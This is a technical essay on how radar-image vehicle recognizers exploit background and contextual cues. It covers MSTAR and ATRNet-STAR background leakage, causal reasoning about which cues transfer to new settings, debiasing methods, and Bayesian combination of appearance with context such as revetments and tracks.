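The hedge is useful for finding vehicles and worthless for naming them.

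Each claim becomes doubtful outside its own population. In the field, different types of vehicle keep to different places. Chinese missile launchers often stand on prepared pads, which is rare for tanks, so background can carry class information even between two military vehicles. Blacknell tested his detector on simulated images, which can show that the method uses a preference for hedges but not that real crews have one. Experience in Kosovo supports the assumption only in part. Serbian forces used woods, but they also used villages, where a preference for hedges would have directed the search away from them.

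Dong and colleagues support their view with a causal diagram that runs from the image, through the features the network extracts from target and background, to the predicted label. The diagram describes how a network comes to use background, but it leaves out the commander or range officer who decided where the vehicle would stand. It therefore cannot distinguish a shared plan from a collection artifact. Both would appear as background features with an arrow to the label, and the proposed remedy would suppress both.

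### Four more meanings of "spurious"

Li and colleagues call the link between background and class spurious, but that word has several meanings, which makes the dispute harder to settle. Bell and Wang found four senses besides the statistical one. The most common of these is that a correlation will not generalize to new data. In 104 of the papers they reviewed, "spurious" meant that a correlation was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it could do harm, and in 53 that a person would not use it. Some papers used more than one sense.

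The hedge gets a different verdict under each of them:

- By relevance it is spurious, if the label is "tank", because a hedge is no part of a tank.
- By human-likeness it is acceptable, since a trained analyst would look along the hedges as well.
- By generalization the answer depends on the place. It may hold across the farmland of northern Europe and will be useless in a desert.
- By harm it may be unacceptable even where it holds, because farmers park tractors beside hedges too.

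Relevance depends on which labels are available, even though it looks the most objective of the four. Bell and Wang give the example of an ImageNet photograph of an angler posing with a catch. The correct label is "tench", the species of fish. ImageNet has no class for anglers, so the person counts as irrelevant background, but would be the target if the label were "angler".

Bell and Wang point out that no correlation generalizes to every conceivable setting, so requiring a cue to hold everywhere would make every cue spurious. Even "a different place" is vague, since a cue may hold in another city but fail on another continent.

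### Which probability should carry over?

The causal direction between a cue and the target helps predict whether the cue will still work in a new setting. Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish causal prediction, which infers an effect from its cause, from anticausal prediction, which infers a cause from its effect. Reading a handwritten digit is anticausal because the writer's intention to write a 7 produced the image, and the software infers that intention from the image. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) observes that classifiers solve anticausal problems more often than causal ones. Recognizing a vehicle from its shape or its tracks is anticausal, while inferring one from a road is causal.

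Their central assumption is that the process turning a cause into an effect does not change merely because the cause becomes more or less common. A tank presses on soft soil in the same way whether the area holds five tanks or five hundred. For a trace, therefore, the quantity to carry over is

P(tracks | vehicle),

the probability of tracks given a vehicle. The probability that somebody searching actually wants, P(vehicle | tracks), has to be worked out afresh with Bayes' theorem.

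Suppose, again with invented numbers, that tracks lead into 80 percent of the forest clearings that hide a vehicle and 8 percent of those that do not, a likelihood ratio of 10. In a busy sector, where one clearing hides a vehicle for every 10 that do not, tracks raise the odds to 1:1, or 50 percent. In a quieter sector, with one for every 100, the same tracks raise them only to 1:10, or 9 percent. A network that learned in the busy sector that tracks mean a 50 percent chance of a vehicle would be badly overconfident in the quiet one, even though vehicles leave tracks the same way in both.

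The rule is reversed for an enabling condition. If a new area has more roads, P(vehicle | road) should carry over unchanged. But this holds only if everything else that puts vehicles on roads, including the size of the force and the amount of civilian traffic, stays the same, which is unlikely in a war.

The causal direction also affects whether unlabelled images help. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that they do not help with causal prediction. Unlabelled images of roads show what roads look like, but not which vehicles use them. Unlabelled images of tracks, however, might fall into groups, such as wide tread marks and narrow tyre marks, that correspond to kinds of vehicle. A recognizer that uses both roads and tracks predicts the vehicle from both causes and effects, a combination that *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) treats mathematically.

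These rules don't apply to revetments and escorting radars, because Schölkopf and colleagues assume that no hidden factor influences both cause and effect. A shared plan that places the cue with the target is such a factor. If the plan changes, P(revetment | launcher) and P(launcher | revetment) may both change. The same is true of a collection artifact. A designer who knows the causal structure of these cues mostly learns that neither probability is safe to reuse without measuring it again.

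### An enemy can change the cue

In the cases so far, nobody changed the surroundings in order to mislead, but someone could. According to *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015), predictions from a causal model generally still work when someone deliberately alters the inputs, while predictions from any other kind of model can be very wrong. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose numbers help to predict the human birth rate even though importing storks would not raise it.

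An enemy can fake signs of a launcher by digging an empty revetment or driving a truck around a field to leave tracks. An enabling condition, such as a road, is harder to fake, because a road that looks convincing from the air is usually good enough to drive on. The two kinds of cue also differ when an enemy removes them. Sweeping away tracks does not move the vehicle that made them, but destroying the only bridge to an island keeps heavy vehicles off it.

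Roads and water are therefore the most robust cues against deception, but they are also among the weakest for deciding what a vehicle is. Traces and shared plans can be far more informative, but an enemy can use a bulldozer to fake them.

### Looking for links that stay the same

A designer who doesn't know why a cue goes with the target can instead collect data in several settings, which this literature calls environments, and see which links hold in all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the idea with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can score well by classifying the landscape. Their method looks for a representation of the images for which the same classifier is best in every environment. If pasture goes with cows more strongly in some environments than in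 others, a classifier that relies on pasture can't be the best in all of them, so the method should discard the pasture cue.

Such methods depend heavily on the choice of environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states that the spurious link has to vary across the training environments. If crews at five test ranges all parked the tanks on grass and the trucks on gravel, grass would look like a stable property of tanks. Even with varied data, these methods can fail. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs a simple case in which invariant risk minimization selects a predictor that generalizes worse to new environments.

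Peters and colleagues use invariance more cautiously. They keep every model whose predictions are equally accurate across the settings and show that, with high probability, the causal model is among them. Other models may also pass this test, so passing it does not prove that a link is causal.

Sorting cues by why they go with the target helps the designer decide which environments to collect. For tracks, the designer should vary soil and weather; for roads, the mix of civilian and military traffic; and for revetments, the army or at least the period. Ten areas of wet farmland held by one brigade would not really be ten environments for tracks, and they would be only one for revetments.

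### Using an unstable cue with care

Dropping every unstable cue would discard useful evidence. A revetment may be strong evidence in one region and weak in the next, but knowing its strength in each would make it useful in both. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) shows how to adjust such a cue in a new region without any labelled examples from there.

Coloured digits illustrate the problem. A digit's shape gives the right label 75 percent of the time in every dataset. Colour is often a better guide, but its link with the label changes from one dataset to another. The method first labels the images in a new dataset provisionally, by shape alone. It then uses these labels to learn how colour relates to the label in that dataset, corrects for their errors, and combines shape with colour.

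The correction is the surprising part, and a simplified version with invented numbers shows why it can work. An area holds 1,000 vehicles of about the right size, 330 of them in revetments. A recognizer that looks only at the vehicle flags 80 percent of launchers and 10 percent of other vehicles. In this area it flags 170 vehicles, including 75 of those in revetments. If *L* is the number of launchers and *R* the number of launchers in revetments, then

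0.8 *L* + 0.1 (1,000 − *L*) = 170, so *L* = 100  
0.8 *R* + 0.1 (330 − *R*) = 75, so *R* = 60

So 60 percent of the launchers stand in revetments, compared with 30 percent of the other vehicles (270 of 900), which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. Treating every flagged vehicle as a launcher and every unflagged one as something else would have given 44 percent against 31 percent, a ratio of only 1.4. Nobody had to identify any vehicles in the new area to get the estimate, even though more than half of the flagged vehicles were not launchers. Eastwood and colleagues prove that a stable predictor only slightly better than chance can be enough, given sufficient unlabelled data.

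The main condition is that the two kinds of evidence must be independent within each class. Here that means the recognizer must make errors at the same rate inside revetments as outside. This is doubtful for radar, because an earth wall can hide part of a vehicle or add bright echoes. If the recognizer then mistakes more trucks for launchers inside revetments, the calculation will overestimate how strongly a revetment indicates a launcher. A designer could test for this by parking known vehicles inside and outside revetments.

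Eastwood and colleagues call a feature stable if the probability of the label given the feature is the same in every environment. By that definition, even the shape of a launcher is unstable, because a launcher-shaped smear is more likely to be a launcher where launchers are common. The calculation above avoids this problem because it uses the recognizer's error rates for each class, which are the kind of quantity that Schölkopf and colleagues expect to carry over from one environment to another.

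### Where the four reasons fall short

The four reasons can't simply be ranked from traces at the top to collection artifacts at the bottom, because a cue can be unreliable even when the target causes it. A tank makes tracks, but it may leave none on rock, and on a beach the next tide will remove them.

An accidental link between a cue and a target can also last. Suppose a missile regiment is based beside a lake because the army already owned the land. The missiles don't need the lake, but it will help identify that regiment for as long as the base stays open. Even a collection artifact does no harm if the recognizer is used only on the range where the data was collected, for example to keep score in exercises.

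Cues can also change type. Prose (1986) reported in *Map showing areas of visible land disturbances* that the networks of dirt roads at the wartime camps in the Mojave were still easy to identify, partly because campers and hunters kept using them. The roads began as a trace of the army and became an enabling condition for civilian trucks. Somebody who assumed that a truck was military because it was on one of these roads would probably have been right in 1943 but usually wrong by 1986.

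Knowing why a cue goes with the target helps predict what will go wrong when a recognizer relies on it. Whether to use the cue is a separate decision that depends on how strong the measured link is, where the recognizer will be used, and how serious an error would be. Any cue in the table below can also be an artifact of data collection if the training images happened to pair it with one class.

| Cue | Why it goes with the target | Usual failure | What to check |
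|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Enabling condition: heavy vehicles need a firm surface | Civilian traffic uses the same road, or vehicles leave it to hide | How much of the traffic is military; whether the map is current |
| Revetments | Shared plan: somebody built them to protect equipment | Empty, holding a decoy, or holding another kind of vehicle | Whether the vehicle itself is visible; what else this army protects in the same way |
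| Water | Enabling condition for ships, barrier to most land vehicles | Civilian vessels use it too; tides, ice and floods move its edge | Water level on the date of the image; whether the object could be amphibious |
| Tracks | Trace: a vehicle made them | The vehicle has left, or was civilian | The dates of the images before and after they appeared; whether their width fits and they lead to the object |
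| Co-located equipment | Shared plan: the unit deploys together | The unit disperses, changes its formation or sets out decoys | Whether the recognizer identified the neighbours from their own appearance; how the unit has deployed recently |

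## Ruling out cues created by the data collection

Radar images of parked vehicles provide the best-documented case of a cue accidentally created during data collection. Most of the evidence concerns MSTAR, the public collection of SAR chips that more than half of SAR recognition studies still use. Networks now identify its ten vehicle types with about 99 percent accuracy, but a network shown only the surrounding grass can still identify nearly three quarters of the vehicles correctly.

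### Why the grass matched the vehicle

Sandia National Laboratories flew the radar in the 1990s, with funding from the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The ten types include tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. The vehicles stood on flat grassland while the radar imaged them from every side. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, then has to identify the vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees. Dong and colleagues note that the same individual vehicles appear in both sets.

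The training and test images also show the same ground. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, which introduces a newer collection, point out that MSTAR covers three grassland sites but that most of the public images come from one of them. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, add that all the images of one vehicle type often share a background. If each vehicle stayed parked in its own place for both radar passes, its training and test chips would show the same patch of grass, and other vehicles' chips would show different patches. This is the most likely explanation, but it remains a guess, and Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, notes that the collection details that might settle it are not public.

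Grass that looks uniform to a visitor can look quite varied to a radar. Li and colleagues list the height, density and water content of the vegetation among the things that change its echo. These can affect both the texture of the ground in the image and its brightness. To compare brightness across vehicle types, they used the signal-to-clutter ratio, which is measured in decibels:

signal-to-clutter ratio = 20 × log₁₀(average vehicle pixel ÷ average ground pixel)

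A vehicle four times as bright as the ground has a vehicle-to-ground ratio of 12 decibels. The ratio differed across the ten vehicle types, and the pattern was much the same in the training and test images. Some of that difference probably comes from the vehicles themselves, since some reflect more energy than others. But the ratio also changes with the grass, and a network trained on MSTAR cannot separate the two effects.

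### How much the ground gives away

Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with showing, in 2004 and 2005, that several radar recognition methods scored well by using ground that was identical in the training and test images. Shaya measures this effect with a modern network and tests whether it persists in newer data.

Shaya centred a square on each vehicle and blanked the pixels either inside or outside it by setting them to zero. Blanking the inside leaves only the ground, while blanking the outside leaves the vehicle and whatever lies close by. For each version, Shaya trained a fresh copy of ConvNeXt-Small, pretrained on ordinary photographs, and tested it on chips masked in the same way. The square was the same size for every vehicle, so the network could not use it to infer the vehicle's size. Another version showed the network only the square's position, to check whether it could identify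 the vehicle's type from its position in the chip. The figures below are percentage accuracies averaged over three training runs.

| What the network saw | MSTAR, 10 types | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes, 40 types | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Square around the vehicle | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Ground only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Position of the square only | not needed, vehicles centred | 5.2 | 5.2 |
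| Chance | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The 73.3 percent for MSTAR comes from a frame of ground only 16 pixels wide around the edge of the chip. This ground could still hold traces of the vehicle. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues warn in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that radar energy can bounce between a vehicle and its surroundings and show up outside the vehicle's outline. A vehicle also casts a radar shadow, whose length depends on its height. MSTAR's pixels are about 0.2 metres apart, so the frame begins nearly 10 metres from the vehicle's centre. At 15 degrees, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow about 9 metres long (2.5 ÷ tan 15°), which could reach the frame. But shadows probably explain little of the result, because a smaller square left more of the shadow and nearby ground visible and still gave only 74.9 percent.

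The cue was probably texture more than brightness, because Shaya rescaled the contrast of every chip using only its visible pixels, which removes most of the information about the ground's overall brightness. The effect does not depend on a large network, since a small one trained from scratch reached 61.8 percent on the same 16-pixel frame and 39.9 percent on a frame 8 pixels wide.

The 98.5 percent for the square around the vehicle is weaker evidence than it looks, because a seven-metre tank covers only about 15 percent of a 64-pixel square in MSTAR, and most of the rest is grass and shadow. Better evidence that the vehicle is enough comes from a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing, cited by Shaya, which used outlines that followed the vehicle's shape. Their network still scored 97.2 percent. A network can therefore learn to recognize MSTAR vehicles from the vehicles themselves, but it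 doesn't have to do so to score well on the standard test.

### What a trained network relies on

Shaya's 73.3 percent shows how much a network can learn from the ground alone. A network trained on whole chips might use the ground much less. One can test this by training on whole chips and hiding parts of the image only during the test.

Belloni and colleagues used outlines of the vehicle and its shadow to hide parts of MSTAR image chips from a network. Accuracy fell from 98 percent on whole chips to 27 percent when they hid the vehicle and 33 percent when they hid the ground. The results varied widely between vehicles. The network identified the BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier, 70 percent of the time from the ground alone but 6 percent of the time from the vehicle alone. It identified the ZSU, an anti-aircraft vehicle, 99 percent of the time from the vehicle alone.

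The loss from hiding the ground may be somewhat exaggerated, because the network was never trained on images of vehicles surrounded by solid black, and an unfamiliar image can cause errors regardless of what has been removed.

Li and colleagues wanted a single figure for how much each region contributes. They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Each player receives the average of what it adds, taken over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter, meaning the ground. If *v* is the network's result when it sees only the regions named, the clutter receives

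⅓ [*v*(clutter) − *v*(nothing)]  
+ ⅙ [*v*(vehicle, clutter) − *v*(vehicle)]  
+ ⅙ [*v*(shadow, clutter) − *v*(shadow)]  
+ ⅓ [*v*(everything) − *v*(vehicle, shadow)]

The accuracies that Belloni and colleagues measured can serve as an example, assuming that a blank chip would give 10 percent, the rate for guessing:

⅓ (23 − 10) + ⅙ (65 − 34) + ⅙ (27 − 16) + ⅓ (98 − 33) = 33 points

The same calculation gives 41.5 points for the vehicle and 13.5 for the shadow. With the clutter's 33 points, these make up the 88 points between guessing and full accuracy, so the clutter's share is about 38 percent.

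Li and colleagues used the network's score for the correct class instead of its accuracy, and filled the hidden regions with faint noise instead of black. They found that clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent across eight networks. ConvNeXt-Tiny had both the highest share and the highest test accuracy, 98.2 percent, so anyone choosing a network by its MSTAR accuracy would have picked the one that relied most on clutter.

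Li and colleagues also tested whether brightness was part of the cue. For each chip, they drew a random signal-to-clutter ratio between 11 and 14 decibels and rescaled the ground to match it, leaving the vehicle unchanged. For example, if a chip started at 17 decibels and drew 13, they would brighten its ground by a factor of 1.6. This broke the link between the ratio and the vehicle type. The networks then relied less on the ground, but those with many parameters still relied on it heavily. Rescaling leaves the ground's texture intact, and Li and colleagues suggest that larger networks can memorize more of it. This fits Shaya's result, in which the ground remained informative after most of the brightness information was gone.

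### A larger collection with the same fault

Collecting images in more varied scenes than one grass field does not necessarily remove background cues. Liu and colleagues criticize MSTAR for the false link between its vehicles and their background, and they built ATRNet-STAR partly to add variety. They used a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to trucks, in a city, a factory, woodland, and open areas of sandstone and bare soil. The public release holds 97,375 chips. A network can still identify 63.3 percent of the vehicles in this collection from the ground alone.

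A network that recognized only the scene would score about 3 percent, so scene recognition can't explain this result. Woodland and bare soil contain only 11 of the 40 types, so recognizing either one narrows the choice, but together they supply less than a tenth of the images. The network must have used something much more local, most likely the particular spot where each vehicle stood. Liu and colleagues moved the vehicles in the city and factory scenes, but not often, because of the time and expense.

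The way they divided the images makes such spots easy to exploit. In the standard test they assigned 70 percent of the chips to training and 30 percent to testing at random. As Shaya points out, images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts some of them on each side. The radar also recorded four polarizations, meaning combinations of the directions in which the radar wave vibrates when sent and received, so there are usually four chips of the same vehicle from the same viewpoint. If the split treated every chip independently, the chance that at least one of the other three went into the training set is

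1 − 0.3³ = 97 percent

for any chip in the test set. The test then largely measures whether a network can recognize a scene it has already seen.

The test images have to come from different places than the training images, because even a non-random split can leave the ground as a cue. MSTAR's standard split goes by viewing angle, but each vehicle is on the same ground in both sets, so a classifier can still use the ground to identify it. Splitting by date or radar band would fail in the same way if nobody moved the vehicles.

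Some of the 63.3 percent may come from legitimate information in shadows. Shaya's square for this collection was 80 pixels wide, so its edge was at most about six metres from the vehicle's centre. A van two metres high casts a shadow more than seven metres long when the radar looks down at 15 degrees, so the shadow's end could remain visible. Steeper views, which make up most of the images, have much shorter shadows. Blanking the shadow as well would remove its contribution from the figure.

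### What happens on new ground

A high score from the ground would be desirable if the network had learned where vehicles tend to go. For instance, heavy trucks might keep to hard surfaces, and knowing this could remain useful elsewhere. To test whether what the network learned carries over to other scenes, Shaya used a second split of ATRNet-STAR, with training images from the two open scenes and test images from the city, factory and woodland.

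On held-out chips from the training scenes, the network reached 75.6 percent accuracy from the ground alone. In the new scenes it reached 6.9 percent, only slightly more than the 5.2 percent from the position of the square, so almost nothing it had learned about the ground carried over. This makes sense because staff had placed all 40 types in the sandstone scene and the drivers did not choose where to park, so the images contained no parking habits for a network to learn.

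Training with the background also reduced accuracy in new scenes. A network trained on whole chips correctly identified 22.8 percent of the vehicles in these scenes, while one trained only on the square around the vehicle identified 30.8 percent. The whole-chip network did worse in the city, the factory and the woodland. The background is a shortcut because it helps the network identify vehicles in the places where it was trained but causes errors elsewhere.

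But the background explains only a small part of the failure. With whole chips, accuracy fell by 74 points between the training scenes and the new ones, and removing the background recovered 8 of those points. Some harmful ground remained, since a typical vehicle's bounding box fills only about a third of the 80-pixel square. The vehicles themselves also look different in cluttered places, which would be a problem even for a recognizer that ignored the surroundings completely. Liu and colleagues describe buildings and roadside trees that block the radar's view of a vehicle, and woodland trees whose echoes overlap the vehicle's.

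The change from open ground to a city is also severe. A milder test would move each vehicle to a different patch of the same sandstone, which would help distinguish errors caused by memorizing one parking place from errors caused by an unfamiliar kind of terrain.

### Pretraining on radar images doesn't help

A network first trained on radar images might rely more on the vehicle than ConvNeXt, which was first trained on photographs. SARATR-X is one such network. It learned from about 180,000 SAR images by filling in parts that its developers had hidden. Shaya then adapted it to the same tasks as ConvNeXt.

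With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2 percent on MSTAR and 67.5 percent on the familiar scenes of ATRNet-STAR, 6 and 4 points more than ConvNeXt. On whole chips the two were almost equal, so the ordinary benchmark score did not show that SARATR-X could extract more from the background. In the new scenes, SARATR-X scored only 16.8 percent on whole chips and 26.1 percent on the square around the vehicle, so the background lowered this network's accuracy too.

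Shaya's suggested explanation is that filling in hidden parts of radar images teaches a network to model terrain texture well. This is plausible because most of a typical radar image is terrain, but nobody has tested it here. The evidence also comes from only one pretrained network and one way of adapting it. Which network does better in new scenes seems to depend on the training recipe, since Liu and colleagues found that SARATR-X did slightly better there than ConvNeXt (19.5 percent against 16.5 percent).

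### The viewing angle can become a cue too

A collection can accidentally pair a class with things other than the ground, such as viewing angle. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees and of 10 other types at 15 degrees only, then tested it on all 40 types at 60 degrees. The network correctly identified those 10 types 9.0 percent of the time. When no type had training images at 60 degrees, the figure was 22.4 percent.

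Adding images of other vehicles had therefore made the network worse at recognizing these. It assigned 89.5 percent of their chips to one of the 30 complete types, apparently because it had learned to associate steep views with those types. Military image libraries could easily have this pattern, since an army can image its own vehicles from every angle but may have only a few views of a foreign launcher. A network trained on such a library would tend to label the launcher as a better-documented vehicle. As a simple safeguard, Shaya proposes comparing the angle of each new image with that of the nearest library image of every candidate type, and referring the case to an analyst when the gap is large.

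### Removing the reliance on background

The best time to deal with a collection artifact is before the radar flies. If staff park every vehicle type on every patch of ground in turn, the ground doesn't indicate which type is parked on it. To test performance in new surroundings, they should also keep some patches out of the training data. Belloni and colleagues similarly used different laboratory backgrounds for training and testing, with scale models of three vehicles. Their network scored 92.5 percent, compared with 98.2 percent for a similarly trained network on MSTAR, but the vehicles and conditions differ too much to attribute the gap to the background.

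Most designers have to work with existing images, but they can try to remove background cues by cutting away everything except the vehicle. Peng and colleagues trained a network on exact cutouts of vehicles and their shadows, and swapping the ground made no difference to it. However, the exact outlines came from three-dimensional models of the vehicles, so this method requires knowing which vehicle is in the image before cutting it out. When they used an automatic outlining method instead, the network lost 40.9 points on unfamiliar ground.

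Their own remedy changes the training rather than the test images. For each training chip, they make a copy with the ground blanked out or replaced by random noise. They train the network to name the vehicle in both versions and to produce similar internal features for both, with the largest penalties on the features that changed most. This is a form of contrastive training, which teaches a network what to treat as alike. When Peng and colleagues pasted the vehicles onto real ground from elsewhere in MSTAR, networks with ordinary training lost between 48 and 73 points of accuracy. With the new training, all six networks lost fewer than 5. Clutter's Shapley share fell below 10 percent in all six, and accuracy on the standard test dropped by at most 1.3 points.

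Most of that gain seems to come from showing the network altered ground. Matching the internal features added a little over 4 points to the gain from the altered copies alone. The trained networks were also less robust to a change in brightness. When Peng and colleagues made the original ground 3 decibels brighter, three of the six still lost between 17 and 22 points.

*Dual Contrastive Learning Model Based Background Debiasing in SAR ATR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) swaps real ground between chips during training. The method trains the model to produce similar features for the same vehicle on different ground, and different features for different vehicles on the same ground. It scored 94.35 percent on swapped backgrounds, against 54.36 percent for a standard contrastive method. But the replacement ground in the test came from MSTAR chips of other vehicle types, so the test closely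 resembled the training.

Another approach separates the vehicle's features from the ground's inside the network and passes only the vehicle's features to the classifier. *Feature Disentanglement Based on Dual-Mask-Guided Slot Attention for SAR ATR Across Backgrounds* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by less than 2 points on new backgrounds, while three ordinary networks fell from between 95 and 99 percent to between 8 and 43. The new backgrounds were simulated noise, which is very unlike a real field. A related method in *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) separates the features without needing outlines for training.

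Causal regularization, proposed by Dong and colleagues, has the weakest evidence. A second network assigns a weight to each feature, and training is supposed to strengthen features of the vehicle and suppress those of the background. It raised the accuracy of four networks on the standard MSTAR test by between 0.9 and 5.8 points. But the background helps on that test, so a higher score cannot show that a network has stopped using it. The weights are also trained only to predict the label better, with no outline marking which features belong to the ground. In MSTAR the ground predicts the label rather well, so the second network could just as easily learn to keep background features.

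The table compares the methods where the figures allow it. The first four rows use the same network, ResNet18, and the same replacement ground.

| Training method | Standard MSTAR test | After the ground was changed | Replacement ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 41.7% | Real, from elsewhere in MSTAR |
| Exact outlines | 97.3% | 97.3% | Same |
| Automatic outlines | 95.2% | 54.3% | Same |
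| Altered copies with matched features | 97.1% | 96.0% | Same |
| Contrastive training with swapped ground | 96.2% | 94.4% | Real, from chips of other types |
| Separated features | 93.9% | 92.0% | Simulated noise |
| Causal regularization, best gain | 98.6% | Not tested | None |

The scores in the third column are weak evidence of how these methods would perform in a new place. Pasting a vehicle onto different ground leaves its pixels unchanged, whereas real trees and buildings hide parts of a vehicle or add echoes to it. In the ATRNet-STAR experiments, networks given images showing mainly the vehicle scored only about 30 percent in new scenes. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark on these scenes, the best network was trained to outline the vehicle as well as identify it, and it reached 33.6 percent.

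### What these methods throw away

None of these methods can distinguish grass that happened to lie under a tank from an earth wall built to protect the tank. A network trained to give the same answer whatever surrounds the vehicle will do so even when there is an earth wall, fresh tracks or a radar vehicle from the same unit nearby, although some of these cues could have been sound evidence.

Whether this loss matters depends on what the recognizer has to predict. In MSTAR, staff decided where each vehicle stood, and discarding the ground removes a point or so of accuracy that came from those placements. The loss would be much greater for a recognizer that has to search the countryside or decide whether a site is occupied. Its designers can make use of context, but only if they train it on images in which real crews chose the positions.

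A tight crop can also remove evidence that belongs to the vehicle. Heiligers and Huizing reached 77 percent accuracy on MSTAR using shadows alone, because a shadow shows the vehicle's height and shape. For this reason, Peng and colleagues used outlines that include the shadow, which a box drawn closely around the vehicle leaves out.

Peng and colleagues are also concerned that a network focused entirely on the target may be more vulnerable to interference with the target. They mean small, deliberate changes to the image, but camouflage netting could cause a similar problem. If a crew hides the shape of its launcher, such a network has almost nothing left to identify it by, even if the launcher stands in the middle of an obvious missile site.

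A designer can keep both kinds of evidence by training the part of the recognizer that names the vehicle to ignore its surroundings, and adding selected contextual cues separately. The part that names the vehicle still needs the background-only test, which takes only one extra training run. If the network does much better than chance with the vehicle and its shadow removed, and staff chose where the vehicles stood, the data collection probably created the cues the network is using.

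## Measuring a cue's strength and combining it with appearance

A recognizer that identifies vehicles from their own pixels can also use context, such as an earth wall or woodland, if its designer adds each cue separately as a stated probability. Anyone can then inspect, dispute or replace that probability. The arithmetic is simple, but it's easy to count the same evidence twice without noticing, which can produce a probability that looks very precise but is badly wrong.

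### A launcher among trucks

Take an area that holds one launcher for every 99 trucks of about the same size. A recognizer that sees only the vehicle reports a match for 80 percent of the launchers and 4 percent of the trucks, a likelihood ratio of 20. Of the launchers, 60 percent stand in revetments, compared with 2 percent of the trucks, a ratio of 30. (All these figures are invented.) If the two kinds of evidence are independent within each class, the ratios multiply:

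posterior odds = 1:99 × 20 × 30 = 600:99  
probability of a launcher = 600 ÷ (600 + 99) = 85.8 percent

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.0% |
| Revetment only | 30 | 23.3% |
| Matching appearance only | 20 | 16.8% |
| Matching appearance, in a revetment | 600 | 85.8% |
| Matching appearance, no revetment | 8.2 | 7.6% |

Counting vehicles explains these numbers. Of 10,000 vehicles, 100 are launchers and 9,900 are trucks. The recognizer flags 80 launchers and 396 trucks, so only about one flagged vehicle in six is a launcher. Of the flagged vehicles, 48 launchers and about 8 trucks are in revetments. The other 32 launchers and 388 trucks are in the open.

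A missing revetment is therefore evidence too. Launchers lack one 40 percent of the time and trucks 98 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.41, which lowers the probability that a matching vehicle is a launcher from 16.8 to 7.6 percent. This applies only if someone checked for a revetment and would have seen one had it been there. If trees hide the ground around the vehicle, the ratio is close to 1 and the probability should stay at 16.8 percent.

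The cue and the recognizer's output must be independent within each class, meaning that the recognizer's error rates are the same inside revetments as outside. Nearly all problems with explicit probabilities arise when this condition fails, and they get worse as more cues are added.

### From vehicles to battalions

Levitt's *Bayesian Inference for Radar Imagery Based Surveillance* (1986) described a design that used many cues at once to infer whole military units from radar images. DARPA and the US Army's topographic laboratories funded the work. Each hypothesis states that a force of a certain type and deployment is at a certain place at a certain time. The hypotheses form a hierarchy in which vehicles make up companies, companies make up battalions, and so on through regiments to divisions. A second hierarchy runs from the specific to the general, so a T-72 is a tank, and a tank is a tracked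 vehicle. A blurred vehicle that can be identified only as tracked can therefore still support a company hypothesis.

The calculation starts with a probability for each vehicle, given its image and the terrain. The software then looks for groups of vehicles that match a stored model of a unit, works out a probability for that unit, and passes the result up as evidence for the next level. For a company, write *H* for the hypothesis that it is there, *C*ᵢ for each of its vehicles, *e*ᵢ for the image evidence for that vehicle, *t*ᵢ for the terrain under it, and *f* for how well the vehicles' positions fit the formation. Then:

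P(*H* | all *C*, *e*, *t*, *f*) = P(*H*) × [P(*f* | *H*, all *C*) ÷ P(*f* | all *e*, *t*)]  
× the product, over all vehicles, of P(*C*ᵢ | *e*ᵢ) P(*C*ᵢ | *t*ᵢ) ÷ [P(*C*ᵢ | *e*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ) P(*C*ᵢ)²]

(Levitt prints P(*H*) inside the product, which would multiply it in once for every vehicle. Under his stated assumptions it belongs outside.) The ratio in the first line is the formation term, which compares how often a real company would show this spacing with how often vehicles on this ground would show it in general. A textbook defensive position therefore adds a lot of evidence, while a ragged cluster adds little. The terrain terms matter less at this level than they seem to. If image and terrain are independent evidence for a vehicle, the terrain terms largely cancel, because terrain was already used to decide whether the vehicle is real.

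The formula is only as good as the independence assumptions behind it, and each of them makes a claim about armies:

- A tank's image bears on the company only by showing that a tank is there: P(*H*, *e* | *C*) = P(*H* | *C*) P(*e* | *C*). This fails if the image also shows a mine plough or extra aerials, which point to a particular kind of unit.
- Once the company and its vehicles are taken as real, the image evidence for one vehicle is independent of the evidence for the next. But a single rain shower or a batch of the same camouflage netting will affect all of them together.
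- A company always has every vehicle in its model, so P(*C* | *H*) = 1. Real companies have breakdowns and losses, and lend vehicles to each other. Levitt himself notes that forces don't always follow doctrine, and that imagery usually covers only part of them.
- Two units with separate evidence, placed where doctrine allows, don't affect each other's probability. In reality companies often deploy side by side, so finding one makes another nearby more likely. In this scheme that support has to come in higher up, through the battalion.
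- The terrain is known for certain, and it matters separately for each vehicle. A flood breaks the certainty, and so does a map that is 30 metres out of line with the image.

The more dangerous half of that last assumption is that each candidate's terrain counts as separate evidence. A commander who hides ten tanks in a wood has made one decision, so their locations are not independent. If being in a wood doubles the odds that a candidate is a tank, software that applies this factor to each of ten candidates in the same wood multiplies their joint odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

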